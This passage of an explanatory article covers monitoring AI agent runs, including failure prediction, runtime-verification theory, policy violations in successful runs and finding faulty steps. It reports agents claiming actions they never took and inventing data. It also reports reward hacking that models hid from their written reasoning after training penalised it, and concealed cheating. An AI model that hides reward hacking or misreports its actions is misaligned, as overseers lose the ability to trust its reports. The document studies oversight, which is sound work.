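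On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, StopLoss lowered Luna's cost per solved task by 4.5%. It stopped 5.0% of the failing runs and 1.0% of the successful ones. On SWE-bench Pro, a more expensive benchmark, it saved 24% with Luna and 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a version built on another base model saved 48% with Sonnet. But the main version also stopped 27.8% of Luna's successful runs on Pro, cutting solved tasks from 144 to 104. That tradeoff may suit someone who wants the cheapest solved tasks and doesn't mind which ones they are. The monitor could achieve these savings by abandoning hard or expensive tasks, without detecting that a particular attempt had gone wrong.

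Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, come closer to separating the attempt from the task. They trained their monitor, FailFast, partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task and tested it on new tasks, but they too report results for all tasks together. The table shows the share of Qwen3.6-27B's failing runs that different versions of the monitor caught, depending on how many successful runs they were allowed to stop by mistake.

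| What the monitor used | 5% of successes stopped | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps so far | 19.8% | 40.7% | 50.9% |
| Problem description, without recent steps | 22.8% | 44.9% | 56.3% |
| Problem description and recent steps | 30.5% | 58.1% | 68.3% |

Reading the recent steps raised the share by 8 to 13 percentage points. This is good evidence that the steps contain useful information, though some of it may be about how hard the task is. The monitor also cannot raise an alarm until 20 steps have passed, and runs last at most 100 steps.

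With the 5% limit, FailFast saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens across four models, the most for Qwen. The tasks it stopped remained unsolved, so Qwen's success rate fell from 66.6% to about 63.4%.

Wang and colleagues also restarted the stopped runs. With the 25% limit, new attempts from scratch solved only about 20% of the tasks on which the stopped run would have failed, compared with 72.5% of those on which it would have succeeded. Many of the correct alarms had evidently fallen on tasks that Qwen usually fails, rather than on bad attempts at tasks it usually solves. Restarting gained only slightly more successes than it lost, so the overall success rate rose by just 0.2 points. It rose by 5.2 points when the new attempt could reuse code from the stopped one, but the restarts then used 43.8% more tokens than running each task once.

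Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report much higher detection rates in *PrefixGuard*. They tuned their monitor to give false alarms on about 10% of successful runs. The share of failing runs it caught, averaged over its settings, ranged from 56.1% on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, to 93.0% on τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench.

The settings differ in how far ahead the monitor predicts, and predicting further ahead catches failures earlier but misses more of them. On τ²-Bench, when the monitor predicted failure within the next three steps, it caught 99.7% of failing runs, but with an average of only 16.5% of the run remaining. When it predicted failure at any later point, it caught 87.8%, with an average of 55.3% remaining, counting missed failures as zero. In these two settings, 11% to 12% of successful runs set off a false alarm.

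PrefixGuard's scores also pool different tasks, and every task in its test data appears in its training data. Knowing the task could therefore account for much of its success. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined 10,832 τ²-Bench runs, the same number that Huang and colleagues used. They predicted each run's outcome only from the same agent's other attempts at the task, and typically reached a pooled AUROC of about 0.86. PrefixGuard's early warnings may be useful to a company that gives its agents the same tasks repeatedly, but nobody has measured how well PrefixGuard works on new tasks.

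Huang and colleagues also used PrefixGuard to check recorded runs against five rules for retail agents, such as cancelling an order only while it is pending. They found violations in 19 of 94 failed runs and 21 of 265 successful ones, and correctly predicting that those 21 would succeed would not have revealed their violations. This result doesn't depend on which runs they compared, because each violation is in the run itself.

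*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses early prediction to shorten benchmark runs. It trains a predictor on other agents' runs of the same tasks, stops a new agent's run once the predictor is confident of the result, and records the prediction as the score. Across three benchmarks, this saved 13% to 26% of steps, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct. On SWE-bench Verified, the ranking of 16 agents hardly changed.

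Much of this seems to come from knowing the tasks. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested EarlyEval on the Qwen3-Coder runs, its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had acted. Its within-task AUROC at that point was exactly 0.5, which is chance. It stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps and was still below 0.58 at the end.

That may be good enough for ranking agents, but EarlyEval could underrate a new agent that solves tasks on which earlier agents failed. Shi and colleagues found that, without runs by Claude Opus 4.5 in the training data, EarlyEval scored three leading agents using that model 1.2 to 4.6 points too low on Terminal-Bench. It scored the average agent 2.0 points too low. The savings are also limited to measurement, since EarlyEval does not help a failing agent.

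Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, address the easier question of whether a run has already gone wrong. They count the steps of a failed run as sound until the first serious mistake that the agent never corrects. Their monitor checks for patterns such as repeated actions and errors. It also prompts the agent several times to state what it intends to do and checks whether the answers agree. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.85 for five models on two sets of website tasks.

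Pan and colleagues kept the training tasks separate from the test tasks, so the monitor couldn't rely on memorising which tasks fail. But they had only about one run per model and task, so the scores also reflect differences between tasks. Some of a monitor's score can also come from how long the run has lasted, because the steps that count as bad come late in a run.

### Comparing attempts at one task

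*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) has the clearest success at predicting outcomes within tasks. It uses 50 runs of each task from each of three models, and includes only tasks that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Its system, Precog-RM, converts a run's actions and the replies to them into a list of numbers. It then predicts success or failure by checking whether this list is closer to the average for known successes or for known failures of the same task.

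With about 33 labelled runs of a task to compare against, Precog-RM had a within-task AUROC of 0.78 to 0.95 on customer-service, software-tool and medical-diagnosis tasks it had not seen in training. With two labelled successes and two failures, it matched the best simpler method with eight of each.

These scores are for completed runs. A run that completes a refund includes the database entry that determines its score, so comparing it with known successes is close to checking it against an answer key. The scores show that the outcome can be identified from the actions and replies in a completed run, but not how early it can be predicted.

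Gill and colleagues also applied the method to unfinished runs, using a version that makes no prediction when its confidence is low. They used it while training a customer-service agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at each task and learns from the differences between good and bad ones. The system stopped an attempt once it could predict the result with high confidence, and gave the agent the predicted reward. This cut training computation by up to 47.3%, and the agent did about as well as one trained in the usual way.

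These savings come from comparing runs of the same task. The method suits training, which already produces labelled attempts at each task. But a shop that handles a customer's refund once has no other attempts to compare it with.

### What a prefix adds to knowing the task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues directly measured how much a run improves predictions of failure beyond the agent's record on the same task. They used 6,727 runs by the 17 models that did everyday assistant tasks. A predictor based only on how often the model had failed its other attempts at the task had a pooled AUROC of 0.894. One based only on the whole current run scored 0.726. Combining the two gave 0.923, so even a complete run raised the AUROC by only 0.029 over the record alone, and the estimated probabilities of failure were no more accurate.

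An overseer that already has a good record of a task should expect a strong agent's first few turns to add very little to its prediction of how the run will end. It can expect to learn more from later turns, from weaker agents, and from work in which early actions are hard to undo. It can also learn more if it has labelled attempts at the same task to compare with the current one.

On an unfamiliar task, an overseer has no record to consult, but the first turns can help show how hard the task is. In the Qwen3-Coder runs, the first turns did not predict which attempt at a task would fail. Across tasks, though, they predicted failure somewhat better than the problem description and repository name did, with a pooled AUROC of 0.66 to 0.67 compared with 0.62. An overseer could use this prediction to decide whether a task is worth the money, but it would have no reason to expect a fresh attempt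 to go better.

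## What do the steps show that the outcome hides?

The first few turns of a run are often weak evidence about how it will end, but they can settle other questions. If the refund agent pays at turn three without having checked who the customer is, the overseer knows then that the agent has broken the shop's rules, whatever happens later.

### Rules that one run can break

Researchers in runtime verification, the checking of programs as they run, distinguish two basic kinds of rule. Safety properties require that something bad never happens, such as paying before checking the customer's identity, and liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, such as paying the refund.

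*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of runs. If a program stops, its run repeats the final state forever.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite prefix has at least one continuation that puts the run in P.

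An agent that breaks a safety property therefore does so at a definite step, and an overseer that follows the steps can catch it there. No prefix can show that an agent has broken a liveness property, because the shop could still pay on the next turn, however long the customer has waited. Once the shop pays, the prefix shows that it has kept the rule.

Many rules combine safety and liveness, such as "pay the refund, but only after checking the customer's identity". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the overlap of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, the safety part contains the runs that never reach a point where P has become impossible. The liveness part contains the runs that satisfy P and the runs that do reach such a point. The runs in both parts are exactly those that satisfy P. The liveness part is a liveness property because every prefix has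 a continuation in it. If P is still possible after the prefix, some continuation satisfies P, and if P is already impossible, every continuation is in the liveness part.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor that sees only the steps so far, and can only stop the program, can enforce only safety properties, because it has no information about future steps or other runs. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, and the monitor has to store only whether the program has read one. A monitor for the identity rule would also need to store only one fact, however long the run, which suits an overseer with little memory.

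A deadline turns some liveness properties into safety properties. In Schneider's example, the guarantee that nobody waits forever for a shared resource becomes a safety property once it sets a maximum wait. An overseer can tell by the end of turn ten whether the agent has broken the rule "pay the customer within ten turns". A monitor that can only stop the agent still can't enforce that rule, because stopping the agent doesn't pay the customer. It would need the power to make the payment itself.

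For some rules, the overseer gains nothing by checking the run before it ends. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024) calls a property monitorable if every prefix has some continuation that would settle the verdict, whatever happened afterwards. The rule "The agent's last message must tell the customer to expect instructions by email" fails this test because, until the run ends, another message could always follow.

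### Rules that compare runs

Suppose the shop requires the agent to treat identical requests the same way, whatever the customer's name. A transcript of one refusal can't show whether the agent obeyed, because that depends on what it would have done for a customer with a different name.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a rule of this kind a hyperproperty. A property is a set of permitted runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by all the runs it can produce. One of their examples is average response time. An overseer can check run by run whether the average within each run is under a second, but not whether the average over all runs is, because a slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough.

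Their example of a leaked secret shows why reading each transcript carefully doesn't help. The rule is that a program's possible outputs must not depend on a secret bit. One program outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, and nothing determines which. It satisfies the rule because its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second program always outputs the secret bit, which violates the rule, but every run of it is also a possible run of the first program.

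A monitor watching real runs has to wait for two customers whose requests differ only in their names, whereas the step simulator can copy the history up to turn seven, change the name and run the agent again. If the agent's policy involves chance, one pair of different decisions proves little, so the overseer has to run both versions many times and compare how often the agent makes each decision.

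Comparing runs also takes more work than checking them one at a time. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that a monitor of single runs can usually discard each one after checking it, while a monitor of hyperproperties has to consider new runs together with the old ones. Comparing every pair in a set of a thousand refunds would take 499,500 comparisons.

For some rules, no number of runs can show whether the agent follows them. One example is the rule "for every request the agent refuses, there is another wording of it that the agent would accept". An overseer that hasn't found an acceptable wording may not have tried the right one, and finding one for every refusal so far doesn't show that the next refusal will have one. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) concludes that hardly any rules combining "for every run" with "there is a run" are monitorable.

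### Successful runs that break rules

The theory shows what an outcome can hide, but not how often agents that reach the right result break rules on the way. PrefixGuard's check of five retail rules found violations in about 8% of successful runs. Studies that check more rules report much higher rates.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, three models attempted each retail and airline task in τ-bench four times. GPT-5 then judged the transcripts, with the company's policy and the correct solution in front of it. It checked whether the agent had:

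- followed the policy;
- described the policy correctly;
- done what it said it had done;
- reported data accurately;
- respected the customer's wishes;
- answered the customer's questions.

The table shows the share of runs that ended correctly and the share that also passed all six checks.

| Agent | Retail: correct result | Retail: also passed the checks | Airline: correct result | Airline: also passed the checks |
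|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of task. On retail tasks, Mistral reached the correct result more often than Kimi, but Kimi more often reached it without a violation.

The researchers read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had rejected, and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the rejections for each model. Some of the mistaken rejections objected only to wording, such as "forfeited" in place of "non-refundable". But the researchers didn't check the runs that GPT-5 had passed, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and this check would not reveal any leniency towards them.

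Many of the violations were statements rather than actions. In the airline runs, false statements about policy or data, which don't show up in the database, made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. Mistral, for example, miscalculated refunds and invented flight details.

Reading the transcripts also exposed three flaws in the benchmark that an overseer who trusted the scores would have missed. Some tasks did not account for every legitimate solution. The check of the agent's wording sometimes accepted an alternative solution that the database check rejected. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to carry out the action and some runs succeeded by accident.

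The share of successes with a violation depends heavily on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* uses a tool called AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a language model check runs against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in 58 runs on τ²-bench, but it broke at least one rule in 48 of them (83%). Across all 140 of Claude's runs, successful or not, AgentPex counted 723 violations, and 449 of them (62%) consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The instructions forbid this, but it need not affect the customer. The study doesn't report how many of the 48 runs would still have a violation if this rule were dropped.

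Other violations were more serious. OpenAI's o4-mini never combined a message to the customer with a tool call, but seven times it skipped the required identity check before changing an account, which neither Claude nor GPT-4.1 did. All three models had similar success rates, between 37.5% and 41.4%, so an overseer that saw only the results would have had no reason to worry about o4-mini in particular.

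An agent's conduct was only loosely related to its results. AgentPex's score for how well an agent's replies followed the rules predicted task failure with an AUROC of 0.68, so it is a poor substitute for checking the result. Checking both can be inexpensive, since AgentPex with a small model took about two minutes and cost about two cents per run, not counting the initial extraction of the rules.

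Newer models also break rules in successful runs. In CXBench, only 13.8% of all runs passed the checks on both result and conduct. The gap between runs that ended correctly and runs that passed both checks was widest in banking, where 94% ended correctly but only 6% also passed the checks on conduct.

A language model judged part of the conduct, but figures from Yu and colleagues suggest its mistakes don't explain the low pass rate. An expert reviewed 120 transcripts and found 27 compliant, while the judge passed 33, so on balance the judge was slightly too lenient. The team had used these transcripts to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on others. Replacing it with a newer model changed the share of runs passing both kinds of check by less than one percentage point.

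The choice of rules mattered much more. By default, the benchmark's software submits a case only after the customer confirms it. When GPT-5.4 could submit cases itself, the share of its runs that passed every check fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. When Yu and colleagues removed the checks on the submission procedure, the share was 18.3%, not significantly different from the original 20.8%. An overseer that sees a 0.8% pass rate needs to know which rules the agent broke before deciding whether to worry.

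### Mistakes that never reach the customer

A faulty step doesn't always lead to a bad result. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) simulated companies in which several AI agents share the work, and tested ten models on five kinds of task. In one task, a finance manager personally favours a discount that the pricing committee has not approved. Agents summarise the discussion, update the customer's record and write to the customer. False information appeared during these handovers in 96 cases, and in 60 of them later steps caught it before it reached the customer.

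Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, a false entry in the company's records doesn't yet break the rule "never tell a customer that an unapproved discount is approved", because an agent can still correct it. The agent breaks the rule when it sends the email. An overseer that stopped the work at the first false entry would have interrupted many cases in which an agent was going to correct the error.

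Later steps can catch a mistake only if they are designed to detect that kind of mistake. In another task, one agent requested information from a specialist agent on someone else's behalf. In 73 cases, the specialist revealed information that the person was not allowed to see, and the first agent passed it on in 70 of them. The specialist could have asked what the person was permitted to see, but never did in 90 runs. After Ma and colleagues changed the system to send the person's permissions with the request, there were no improper disclosures in 20 new runs with one model.

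Ma and colleagues also describe violations that are easier to see in the outcome than in the steps. Several service agents could each give a customer a small credit, and the company capped the total. In 47 of 60 runs, the total exceeded the cap, even though each agent could stay within its own limit. An overseer reading one agent's transcript might miss the violation, but would find it by adding up the credits at the end. As with hyperproperties, the overseer has to look at several records together, but here it only needs their total.

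### When the written steps are unreliable

An overseer can usually trust the record of an agent's tool calls, because the software that runs the tools keeps it. The agent's own account is less dependable. In the airline runs, GPT-5 sometimes wrote that it would carry out an action after the customer had confirmed it, but never made the tool call. An overseer can catch this by comparing the agent's messages with the record. It has no such record for checking a model's written reasoning, which may leave out what led the model to act.

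Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended) to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

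During training, the model's reasoning used 61% fewer terms related to hacking, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer that counted mentions would have concluded that hacking was declining when it was increasing.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though the comparison covers only two runs. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

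Anwar and colleagues' translation model also learned to write reasoning that concealed its cheating, but they had rewarded it for satisfying a monitor. In Google's case, nobody intended the training to affect the reasoning. Training can therefore reduce how much a monitor can gain from reading a model's reasoning, and the developer may not notice.

The model's reasoning was still useful at the end of Google's run, since nearly two-thirds of the hacks appeared in it. An overseer who finds a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning has strong reason to investigate, but finding no mention is only weak evidence that the model did the task properly.

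An overseer may also not know how much control a model has over what it writes. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a test of how well models control the content of their reasoning. The test didn't exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew about this ability at the time. A high score makes clean-looking reasoning less reassuring, though it doesn't show that a model has hidden anything.

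## How many steps must be checked to find where a run went wrong?

When a refund ends with the wrong database entry, the shop needs to know which turn to fix. Suppose the agent opened the wrong order at turn four, read out the wrong item at turn five and entered the wrong return at turn nine. The error reached the database at turn nine, but the agent made its first mistake at turn four.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the paper counts the earliest. Three experts labelled the decisive step in 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. This took them 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per run, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels.

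### Labels for steps and labels for outcomes

An overseer could instead train a program to find the bad steps. Process supervision trains the program on labels that mark each step of a run as good or bad. Outcome supervision uses only labels for how the run ended, which take far less work to collect and often require no human.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, is the best-known early comparison of step labels with outcome labels. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to maths problems, stopping at the first wrong step in each solution. The step labels therefore give the same information as an outcome label when a solution is correct, and also show where the first error is when it is wrong.

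The team trained one model on step labels and another on outcome labels, then had both choose from 100 attempts at each of 234 recent exam questions. The model trained on steps chose a correct attempt for 72.9% of the questions, and the model trained on outcomes did so for 63.8%. The most common answer was correct for 61.3%.

The two models had been trained on different solutions, so the team repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with the same solutions for both, using the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels gave better results than training on outcome labels at every amount of data. Focusing the labelling on wrong solutions that an earlier model had rated highly made it about 2.6 times as data-efficient. On easier school maths, Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between step and outcome supervision in 2022.

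### When outcome labels are enough

Step labels may have won because they contain information that outcomes lack, or because the training methods of 2023 made poor use of outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue for the second explanation. They consider a learner with *N* recorded runs of *H* steps. Each step has a score, but the learner sees only the total for each run. It looks for a rule that assigns scores to steps so that the sums match the totals, then uses that rule to estimate the average total of some other policy. With high probability, the error of the estimate is at most a constant times

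*H*^(3/2) · √(*C* · ln(|ℛ|/δ) / *N*)

where |ℛ| is the number of candidate scoring rules and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. *C* is the coverage coefficient. To find it, compare how often the other policy takes a given action in a given situation with how often the recorded policy did, and take the largest ratio. If a new refund agent enters returns without a yes in 40% of runs and the old agent did so in 2%, *C* is at least 20. If the old agent never did so, *C* is infinite and the bound is useless.

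For a fixed error, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to *C* and to the cube of the run length *H*. If *C* stays the same, doubling the run length multiplies the number of runs needed by eight. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, up to polynomial factors in *H*.

A polynomial factor can still make a large practical difference. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an advantage for step labels that grows like *n*/ln *n* for runs of *n* steps. Ignoring constant factors, a learner with step labels needs 6.7 times fewer runs at 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer at 100. If one step label in ten is wrong, the advantage shrinks by 36%.

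### How the signal from an early step fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, is much more pessimistic about outcome labels. He studies multi-stage processes, such as making a computer chip, in which a final test shows whether the product works but not which stage caused a failure.

Each stage obscures evidence of what happened in earlier ones. Suppose a part is either good or bad, and every stage turns 4% of good parts bad and repairs 4% of bad ones. A part's grade after one stage is strong evidence of its original grade, but its grade after fifty stages is almost no evidence. Emadi measures this loss with a contraction coefficient η, the largest share of the statistical difference between two groups of parts that can remain after a stage. A stage with η = 0 erases the difference entirely, while one with η = 1 may preserve all of it. In this example, η = (1 − 2 × 0.04)², or about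 0.85.

Let Δ² be the difference that a fault at stage *t* makes immediately afterwards, measured by the chi-squared divergence, a standard distance between two sets of probabilities. By the final stage, *H*, at most η^(*H*−*t*) · Δ² of it remains. Telling a faulty stage from a sound one by outcomes alone takes roughly one divided by that number of samples. An overseer with *n* samples can therefore trace faults back at most about

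ln(*n*Δ²) / ln(1/η)

stages from the end. Emadi calls this the critical horizon.

He gives the example of a 50-stage chip process with 10,000 test wafers and a signal strength Δ² of 0.2. With η = 0.85, the horizon is about 47 stages, so final tests can't reveal a fault in the first few. With η = 0.90, it is about 72 stages, so final tests can in principle reveal a fault at any stage. Doubling the number of wafers at η = 0.85 extends the horizon by only about four stages. In a simulation with η = 0.7 and 1,000 samples, the formula gave a horizon of about 26 steps, and a simple classifier did no better than chance from about 23 steps back.

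A fault that can't be detected from outcomes also has little effect on them. In the chip example with η = 0.85, a fault 50 stages from the end changes the share of working chips by at most about 0.4 percentage points. An overseer that cares about conduct still can't ignore the fault, but one that cares only about the success rate can ignore it for now. The fault may have a larger effect later, because once engineers make the other stages more reliable, fewer of the affected chips will fail for other reasons.

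### Why the two results are compatible

Jia and colleagues assume that the recorded runs cover what the other policy does. Emadi points out that in long processes where any step can fail, *C* grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Suppose the recorded agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and the overseer wants to judge a policy that gets every step right. After 50 steps, only about 0.5% of recorded runs are still free of errors, compared with all of the other policy's runs, so *C* is at least 194. After 100 steps, it is at least 37,000. Jia and colleagues' bound still holds, but the number of runs it requires grows exponentially with the number of steps.

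The same can happen with an AI agent whose decisions depend on the whole conversation. Each situation then includes everything that came before, so few situations recur. If a new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each of the ten actions in a run, the ratio for that run is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Coverage stays manageable only if the overseer can treat many histories as equivalent, for instance by recording only whether the customer has said yes.

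The results also concern different questions. Jia and colleagues estimate a policy's average score, which can be accurate even if the learner misjudges some individual steps, while Emadi asks whether one particular step was sound.

Emadi mentions a concurrent proof of an exponential gap between outcome and step feedback, and his description fits *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025). The hard tasks in that paper have only two steps, so the difficulty comes from the scoring rule, which depends on *d* unknown numbers, rather than from the length of the run. The number of attempts a learner needs grows about as fast as *d*² when each step is scored, but exponentially in *d* when only the total is given. Chen and colleagues, who include all three researchers who proved the more optimistic theorem, also prove that outcome labels require only polynomially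 more attempts when a modest set of runs can cover what every candidate policy does.

Labelling segments of a run is a compromise between labelling every step and labelling only the whole run. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies a learner that receives one yes-or-no label for each of *m* equal segments. The chance of a yes rises with the segment's total score but levels off near certainty, so on a long segment with a high total, one better step hardly changes the label. The paper proves that an exponential dependence on segment length is unavoidable. Its guarantee contains the factor exp(*Hr*/(2*m*)), where *H* is the number of steps in the run and *r* is the highest possible score for a step. If *Hr* is 20, this factor is about 22,000 with one label per run and about 7.4 with five.

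An overseer may also benefit from seeing the steps when nobody has labelled them. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) considers a learner that has to predict the last symbol a program will write, where the program produces each symbol from the earlier ones by a fixed rule. If the training examples show every symbol, the number of examples needed does not grow with the length of the run. If they show only the last symbol, the number may stay constant, grow in proportion to the length, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on which rules are possible. The result applies to deterministic programs, but it is a reason to keep full transcripts even for an overseer that only wants to forecast outcomes.

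### Where to put a limited number of checks

With a check partway through a run, a fault at stage 3 only has to show up at the next check rather than at stage 50. If every stage obscures the effects of earlier faults equally, the hardest stage to assess is the one at the start of the longest unchecked stretch, and spacing the checks evenly makes that stretch as short as possible.

Emadi tested different placements of three checks in a simulated process of 20 steps. With checks at steps 5, 10 and 15, the worst error for any step was 0.41. It was 0.69 for a random placement and 0.77 when the checks were bunched near the beginning or near the end.

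In his chip example, the final test costs $10 per wafer and each intermediate check costs $50. The table applies his formula to different numbers of evenly spaced checks, with η = 0.85 and a total error rate of 10%. The figures are minimums because the formula gives only a lower limit on the number of wafers.

| Checks per wafer | Longest unchecked stretch | Wafers needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
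| 0 | 50 stages | 13,700 | $137,000 |
| 1 | 25 stages | 236 | $14,160 |
| 2 | 17 stages | 65 | $7,150 |
| 4 | 10 stages | 21 | $4,410 |
| 9 | 5 stages | 10 | $4,600 |

The first check makes each wafer six times as expensive to test but cuts the number of wafers by a factor of nearly 60. After about four checks, further ones cost more than they save.

Checks should be closer together where stages blur the signal more. Emadi gives each stage a length of ln(1/η), so a stage that blurs more counts as longer. Starting from the beginning, the overseer places each check as late as its number of samples allows. Emadi proves that no other method needs fewer checks. In one example, a customer goes through 50 contacts with a company. The early contacts are very noisy (η = 0.6) and the rest are not (η = 0.95). With 1,000 customers, one check is enough if it comes at contact 16, but a check at the midpoint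 would come too late to detect problems in the first contacts.

Spacing the checks evenly protects against the worst case, in which the fault could be anywhere. A shop that already suspects the identity check should look at that turn instead. The overseer must also be able to judge a step when checking it, and some steps make sense only in light of later ones. An unusual move in a proof, for example, may look like a mistake until a later step uses it.

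### Finding the error by reading the run

Emadi's limit applies to tests that use outcomes alone. A language model given a solution can often identify a wrong step because it has already learned some mathematics, and outcome labels may be enough to improve that ability.

Fan, Cong and colleagues tested this idea in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). A model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, gives a verdict on each step, and then judges whether the whole solution is correct. It earns a reward only if the final judgement is right, and nobody tells it which step verdicts were right.

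Training on 3,200 solutions raised a small model's score on ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions, from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. The model has 4 billion parameters. The score balances finding the first error in wrong solutions against recognising that correct ones have no errors. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training. On agent runs from AgentProcessBench, the small model located the first error 49.1% of the time, up from 43.7% before training.

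Fan and colleagues explain the difference with an inequality. Let *Z* be the model's written reasoning, *Y* the true step labels, *D* the true outcome, and *R* what the model has taken in before it starts to reason. If the model misjudges outcomes with probability *p*, then

I(*Z*;*Y*|*R*) ≥ H(*D*|*R*) − h(*p*) − H(*D*|*Y*,*R*)

The left side is how much information the reasoning contains about the steps. On the right, H(*D*|*R*) is how uncertain the outcome is before any reasoning, h(*p*) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, and H(*D*|*Y*,*R*) is how uncertain the outcome remains to someone who knows which steps were sound. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely at first, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the model is wrong 5% of the time, which subtracts 0.29 bits. If the step labels nearly settle the outcome, leaving 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least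 0.61 bits about the steps. If they leave 0.6 bits, the minimum drops to 0.11.

In mathematics, sound steps usually lead to a right answer, but an agent can fail without taking a clearly wrong step, for example by searching in unproductive places or never looking something up. A model that judges the outcome of an agent's run therefore has less need to judge each step accurately.

Training improved the model's step score by 13.9 points with written reasoning, but by only 0.7 points without it. One older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at judging whole solutions during training, while its step verdicts improved briefly and then deteriorated. It had apparently found a way to recognise wrong solutions without locating the error. An overseer that monitored only the accuracy of the final judgements would have missed this deterioration.

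In agent runs, the consequences of a mistake can also look worse than the mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and spent the following steps on failed attempts to recover. A program that scores each step separately tends to pick one of those attempts as the mistake.

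SOAP starts from failed runs whose steps are unlabelled. It scores each step by how far the step's representation inside a language model departs from the usual pattern. It then passes part of that score back to the earlier steps that the model relied on when reading it. Labels on a fifth of the runs helped to tune the settings.

The table shows how often SOAP and three simpler methods from Zhang and colleagues found the decisive step. In the simpler methods, a language model reads the whole log at once, goes through it step by step, or repeatedly decides which half contains the mistake. All four methods used Qwen3.5-9B.

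| Test set | Whole log | Step by step | Halving | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built teams | 17.5% | 10.6% | 2.7% | 47.6% |
| Who&When, hand-built team | 11.5% | 16.1% | 13.8% | 34.5% |
| Correct-Error | 33.5% | 31.2% | 59.9% | 61.8% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 4.7% | 14.7% | 0.8% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 1.5% | 10.9% | 5.1% | 23.2% |

SOAP did best on every set but still missed the decisive step more than half the time on four of the five. Some of the sets are small. The hand-built team's set has only 58 runs, half of which were used for testing.

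Repeatedly halving a 50-step run narrows it down to one step in only six questions, but all six answers must be right, and deciding which half contains the mistake requires understanding the whole run. A model that answered each question correctly 80% of the time would find the right step in only about 26% of runs.

### Settling a dispute by halving

Halving works much better when the overseer can answer each question without understanding the run. Suppose two companies run the same million-step program for a client and report different results. The client can run a single step but not the whole program.

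1. The client asks both companies for the state of the computation after step 500,000.
2. If the two states match, the client looks for the disagreement in the second half. If they differ, it looks in the first half.
3. It asks about the middle of that half, and so on.

After 20 rounds, the client has found two consecutive steps where the companies agree on the state after the first but disagree on the state after the second. It runs the second step itself to see who is wrong. Twenty rounds are enough because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and a billion steps would take only ten more. The companies can send short fingerprints instead of complete states. A fingerprint is a code computed from the state so that two different states almost never share one.

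Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed this method in 2011 under the name refereed delegation. It guarantees the right result if at least one of the companies is honest, and the client doesn't need to know which one.

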